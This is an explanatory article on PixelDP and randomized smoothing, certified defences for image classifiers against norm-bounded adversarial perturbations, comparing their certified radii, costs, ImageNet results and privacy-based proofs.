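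The paper compared PixelDP with Wong and Kolter's certified defense on SVHN. PixelDP could use a much larger network and had about 93% accuracy on clean images, compared with 79.6% for Wong and Kolter's. In an earlier draft, Wong and Kolter's network was more accurate under large ℓ2 attacks, with 53% compared with PixelDP's 43% at size 0.7. In the published version, PixelDP leads at size 0.5, with 55% compared with 17%. Any perturbation allowed at size 0.5 is also allowed at size 0.7, so unless Wong and Kolter's network changed between versions, the draft's attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

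In the paper's first draft, the CIFAR-100 network kept more than 35% accuracy under attacks of ℓ2 size 10, enough to shift every value in the image by 46 brightness levels. This surprised Lecuyer and colleagues, who tried stronger variants of the attack without success. In the published version, accuracy falls to 0% on every dataset as the attacks grow, which suggests that the draft's attacks were too weak.

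PixelDP's ℓ∞ guarantees are much weaker than those of earlier certified defenses. Raghunathan and colleagues certified 65% accuracy on MNIST against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.1, which can have an ℓ2 size of up to √784 × 0.1 = 2.8. PixelDP's MNIST network with L = 0.3 reached 65% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of only 0.39, about a seventh of what it would need to cover those attacks. On SVHN, Wong and Kolter's defense certified 59.3% accuracy at ℓ∞ size 0.01, which would require an ℓ2 radius of 0.56. PixelDP had similar certified accuracy at about 0.1. This conversion between norms is crude and puts PixelDP at a disadvantage, but Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that its ℓ∞ guarantees are weaker and call for noise designed for ℓ∞.

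Under actual ℓ∞ attacks on SVHN, the gap was smaller. PixelDP was more accurate than Wong and Kolter's network for attacks up to size 0.015 and less accurate for larger ones.

### What it costs

Training a PixelDP network takes almost no extra time. On CIFAR-10, a training step took at most 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.65 seconds without PixelDP, an increase of 1.5%.

PixelDP slows prediction because it runs the network many times on each image. One run took 0.01 seconds, 100 runs took 0.13 and 1,000 took 1.23. Lecuyer and colleagues found that a certificate often needed about 300 runs, which took 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single run. The runs are independent, so several processors can share them, but the total computation stays the same. An application that needs only the predicted class can use a few dozen runs. Its designers can certify a test set once to establish a minimum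 accuracy under attack, then skip certificates for individual images.

### The first certificates on ImageNet

PixelDP was the first certified defense to scale to ImageNet, as its paper claims. Cohen and colleagues accept this, even though they were replacing PixelDP's analysis with a stronger one. They add that in 2019 noise-based smoothing was still the only certified defense shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

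The certified radii were small, however. It took a perturbation of 0.52 to make Inception classify the panda as a teddy bear, more than twice the radius at which PixelDP could certify 40% of ImageNet. Later methods certified larger radii.

### What a certificate leaves uncovered

An ℓ2 certificate provides little guarantee against attacks that are small in another norm. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), an ℓ2 radius r for an image with d values rules out ℓ∞ attacks only up to r/√d. For r = 0.2 and an image at Inception's resolution, which has 268,203 values, this limit is about 0.0004, or a tenth of a brightness level. Changing every value by one full level, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, would be invisible, but the change has an ℓ2 size of 2.03, about ten times the certified radius.

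A certified prediction can also be wrong. Of PixelDP's certified CIFAR-10 predictions, 6.1% were incorrect, and no small perturbation would have changed those wrong answers. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that always predicts the same class with an average score of 0.75. All of its predictions would be certified, but the classifier would be useless.

They also argue that a certificate cannot show whether someone has already tampered with an image. If an attacker alters a picture of a panda enough, the model can certify the label "teddy bear", and small corrections to the image then won't change that wrong label. Researchers tend to overlook this because they start from clean test images with known labels, and a deployed system has neither.

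The objection is weaker if the attacker can only make changes up to a known size, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.2, and any tampering changed it by at most 0.2. The original image then lies within the certified region and gets the same prediction. Any attack therefore made no difference to the prediction, although the certificate cannot be used to detect whether one took place. This reasoning fails if the attacker can exceed the limit, which the certificate does not enforce.

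Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security", because users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect complacency to outweigh the benefit. They offer no evidence on how users respond to certificates, so this part of their argument is a conjecture. The limits of the guarantee itself, however, are mathematical facts, and Lecuyer and colleagues restricted their claims to norm-bounded attacks from the start.

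Certificates may help an attacker, since a certified radius shows where searching for adversarial examples is pointless. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Restricting access to the certificates would not stop the attacker that PixelDP assumes, who knows the whole network and can compute them independently.

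## How loose the bound is, and the tighter certificates that followed

PixelDP's certified radii are small partly because its proof underestimates how robust a noisy classifier is. By 2019, two groups had proved larger radii for the same kind of classifier without changing the network or the noise.

We can compare the results using a classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ directly to the image and predicts one class on each noisy run. A run predicts the top class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Each proof gives an ℓ2 radius that depends only on σ, pA and pB.

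### Three radii for one classifier

PixelDP's Proposition 1 tests one attack size at a time. Cohen and colleagues turned it into a formula for the radius. For an attack of size r, the Gaussian calibration gives δ = 1.25·exp(−σ²ε²/2r²). Substituting this into Proposition 1 and solving for r gives

$$R_{\text{PixelDP}} = \max_{0<\varepsilon\le 1}\; \frac{\sigma\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln\dfrac{1.25\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})}{p_A - e^{2\varepsilon}p_B}}}\,,$$

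where ε must also be small enough to keep pA − e^(2ε)·pB positive. The formula is generous to PixelDP because it picks the best ε and δ for each image, while Lecuyer and colleagues fixed δ at 0.05 in their main experiments.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced ε and δ with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. It has an adjustable order α, and a higher α gives more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under one distribution than under the other. For two Gaussians whose centers lie r apart, the divergence is αr²/2σ², and no later layer can increase it. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest divergence that would let another class overtake the top one. Any attack that stays below it is harmless, which gives the radius

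$$R_{\text{Rényi}} = \sup_{\alpha>1}\; \sigma\sqrt{-\frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(1-p_A-p_B+2\left(\tfrac12\left(p_A^{1-\alpha}+p_B^{1-\alpha}\right)\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)}\,.$$

(The appendix of Cohen and colleagues' paper misprints the outer exponent as 1 − α.)

Cohen and colleagues then found the tight radius:

$$R_{\text{tight}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

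Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

Their proof is easiest to follow with two classes. It assumes only that the network assigns the top class to a share pA of the noisy copies. Among all such networks, it finds the one whose share falls most when an attacker moves the image by r. The move makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely, and the worst network assigns the wrong class to the copies whose likelihood rises most. With Gaussian noise, this rise depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of the attack. The worst network is therefore a linear classifier whose decision boundary is perpendicular to the attack, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original image.

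After the attack, the top class keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) of this network's votes. The share stays above one half when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the tight radius for two classes. Since the real network might be this linear one, no proof can certify a larger radius from pA, pB and σ alone.

The table gives the three radii at σ = 1.

| pA and pB | PixelDP | Rényi | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
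| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.57 | no limit | no limit |

In every row, PixelDP's radius is less than a third of the tight radius, while the Rényi radius is about 80% of the tight radius wherever the latter is finite. PixelDP's radius stops growing at about 0.57σ, even if every possible run predicts the same class, because the Gaussian calibration holds only for ε ≤ 1.

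The tight formula also improves certificates from existing PixelDP runs. In the earlier example of 300 votes, with bounds of 0.84 and 0.16 and noise of 0.25, PixelDP certified a radius of 0.074. The tight formula certifies a radius of 0.25 from the same votes.

### ImageNet results with the tight radius

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet with noise added directly to the images. They certified 500 test images, using 100,000 noisy runs per image and allowing at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The table lists each radius with the noise level that certified the most images at that radius.

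| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0, 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

PixelDP's ImageNet network for L = 0.1 used about the same noise as the network in the first row and had about the same accuracy without an attack (68%), but its certificates ended near a radius of 0.1. The two experiments also differ in the network, the position of the noise and the number of runs (about 300 per certificate for PixelDP). These differences cannot explain the gap at radius 0.5, because with σ = 0.25 PixelDP's proof cannot certify any radius above 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.14, whatever the network or the number of runs.

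The extra runs do increase the radius that the tight certificate gives. If all 300 runs agree, the lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is 0.977, which gives a radius of 0.50 at σ = 0.25. If 100,000 runs agree, the radius is 0.95. Certifying one ImageNet image with that many runs took 110 seconds.

On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a 2018 successor to Wong and Kolter's method, using the same small residual network for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. However, its guarantees hold only with high probability, while the 2018 method's are certain.

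A tight certificate can still understate the robustness of a particular network, since real networks are not linear. To measure the gap, Cohen and colleagues attacked correctly classified ImageNet images just beyond their certified radius R, using the network with σ = 0.25. Their attack averaged the gradient over 1,000 noise draws at each of 20 steps. It found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. So for about half the images, even a perfect certificate could not have doubled the radius. The true share may be higher, because the attack maximized an average loss instead of directly seeking a change in the majority vote.

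Certified accuracy can still rise if the network classifies noisy images more consistently. A later method by Carlini and colleagues removes most of the noise with an image generator, then applies a large pretrained classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports that this method correctly classified and certified 62% of 250 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0, counting certificates of any size. Lyu and colleagues measured 43.6% when they reproduced Cohen and colleagues' approach at the same noise level. The two tests used different images but the same radius formula, so the improvement came from better classification of noisy images.

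### Where PixelDP's slack comes from

The bound is also loose for Laplace noise, so Gaussian noise accounts for only part of the slack. For ℓ1 attacks and Laplace noise of scale λ, Proposition 1 gives a radius of (λ/2)·ln(pA/pB). Li and colleagues proved a radius of −λ·ln(1 − pA + pB), and report that another group showed it to be tight for two classes. With λ = 1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Proposition 1 gives 1.10 and the tighter formula gives 1.61. The gap is smaller than for ℓ2, and PixelDP's radius has no upper limit here because the Laplace calibration holds for every ε.

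This gap arises because Proposition 1 allows for both worst cases at once. At ε = 1.10, where e^ε is 3, it allows for an attack that divides 0.9 by 3 and multiplies 0.1 by 3, making both probabilities 0.3. With only two classes this is impossible, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

The privacy inequality itself rules this case out. It limits the probability of every event, including the event that a run returns some class other than the top one. That probability can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.3, so the top class keeps at least 0.7. In general, the top class keeps at least 1 − e^ε(1 − pA), and the runner-up reaches at most e^ε·pB. The top class's lower bound exceeds the runner-up's upper bound for every attack smaller than −λ·ln(1 − pA + pB), which is Li and colleagues' radius.

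With Gaussian noise, the bound is looser still because PixelDP's calibration formula prescribes much more noise than (ε, δ)-differential privacy requires. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it prescribes noise of 2.54L, although 1.33L would be enough. At ε = 1, the prescribed noise achieves a δ of about 0.001, less than a fortieth of the 0.05 that Proposition 1 deducts.

The exact δ for a given ε is the hockey-stick divergence between the output distributions for the two images. If p and q are their densities, this is the total amount by which p exceeds e^ε·q:

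$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \int \max\left(0,\; p(y) - e^{\varepsilon} q(y)\right) dy .$$

For Gaussian noise and an attack of size r, the integral is

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{r}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{r}\right).$$

The same noise therefore satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, including pairs with ε = 0 or ε above 1. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) singles out hockey-stick divergences because they characterize tight certificates.

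Better (ε, δ) pairs recover most of the lost radius. For an attack of size 1.05σ, the exact curve gives δ = 0.40 at ε = 0, so the attack can change the probability of any event by at most 0.40. If pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the top class's probability stays at or above 0.5 and the runner-up's stays at or below 0.5. With this pair, Proposition 1 certifies every attack smaller than 1.05σ, compared with 0.39σ under PixelDP's calibration. The original formula cannot use this pair because the noise it requires grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

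Using a different (ε, δ) pair with the argument from the Laplace case closes the remaining gap. For an attack of size 1.28σ, the curve includes the pair ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.27. The probability of a vote against the top class can then rise from 0.1 to at most e^0.82 × 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.5, so the tight radius, 1.28σ, follows from ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy. With more than two classes, the best pair for the top class usually differs from the best pair for the runner-up, so a tight certificate needs more than one pair from the curve.

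### The tight radius as a privacy result

Cohen and colleagues replaced the name PixelDP with randomized smoothing because, they wrote, "our improved analysis does not involve differential privacy". Most work on the method followed them for several years. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues, whose team includes PixelDP's first author, returned to the privacy analysis and showed that it yields the same tight radius.

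They used f-differential privacy, which describes the whole curve of pairs with a single function. Imagine an observer who sees one noisy output and has to decide whether it came from the original image or the attacked one. The observer can raise a false alarm on the original image or miss the attack. For every false-alarm rate a, the function f(a) gives the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve. For Gaussian noise and an attack of size r, it is

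$$f(a) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-a) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

A classifier's vote can serve as such a test if the observer declares an attack whenever the vote is not for the top class. The false-alarm rate is then 1 − pA, and the miss rate is the probability of the top class on the attacked image. This probability must therefore be at least f(1 − pA) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), which is the top class's share of votes under attack in Cohen and colleagues' worst-case network.

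If the observer instead declares an attack whenever the vote is for the runner-up, the false-alarm rate is pB, so the runner-up's probability on the attacked image is at most 1 − f(pB). This upper limit equals the lower limit on the top class's probability when the attack size is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The two proofs agree because both rely on the fact that the best statistical test compares how likely the output is under each hypothesis. PixelDP's small radii therefore came from its (ε, δ) accounting, and its link between privacy and robustness was sound.

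### What the privacy link makes possible

Lyu and colleagues get the certificate for their multi-step defense from privacy theory's rules for combining noisy steps. If step i adds noise σᵢ, the radius is

$$R = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Masking the irrelevant parts of the image in the first step leaves an ℓ∞ attacker less to change, so the second step needs less noise. Masking does not help against an ℓ2 attacker, who can concentrate the change on the unmasked pixels. The gain in certified accuracy was large when the relevant region was small. In classifying whether the mouth was open in a photograph of a face, certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ImageNet, the gain was at most 1.6 points.

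*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* guides an image generator over many noisy steps. At σ = 1.5, its best version certified 46.8% of 250 ImageNet test images at radius 0. Carlini and colleagues' one-step method certified 38.4%, and a multi-step method without guidance certified 45.6%, only three images fewer than the guided version. At σ = 1.0, the one-step method was still the best.

Other researchers certify predictions against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test image. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the exact (ε, δ) curves of training and prediction. In one design, N models train on separate parts of the data, and each prediction uses one of them, chosen at random. An attacker who changes m training examples can corrupt at most m models, so the combined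 δ is m/N + (1 − m/N)·δ_test, where δ_test comes from the noise on the test image. Rose and Oprea use divergences to obtain certificates for a wider range of attacks and noise types, without a new proof for each combination.

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses PixelDP's argument and uses certified robustness to protect the privacy of an input. If every image within a certified radius gets the same label, someone who sees only the label cannot tell these images apart. In the paper's test on a face classifier, smoothing cut the success rate from 73% to 4% for an attack that reconstructs representative training images. Smoothing did not stop attackers from copying the model's overall behavior through repeated queries.
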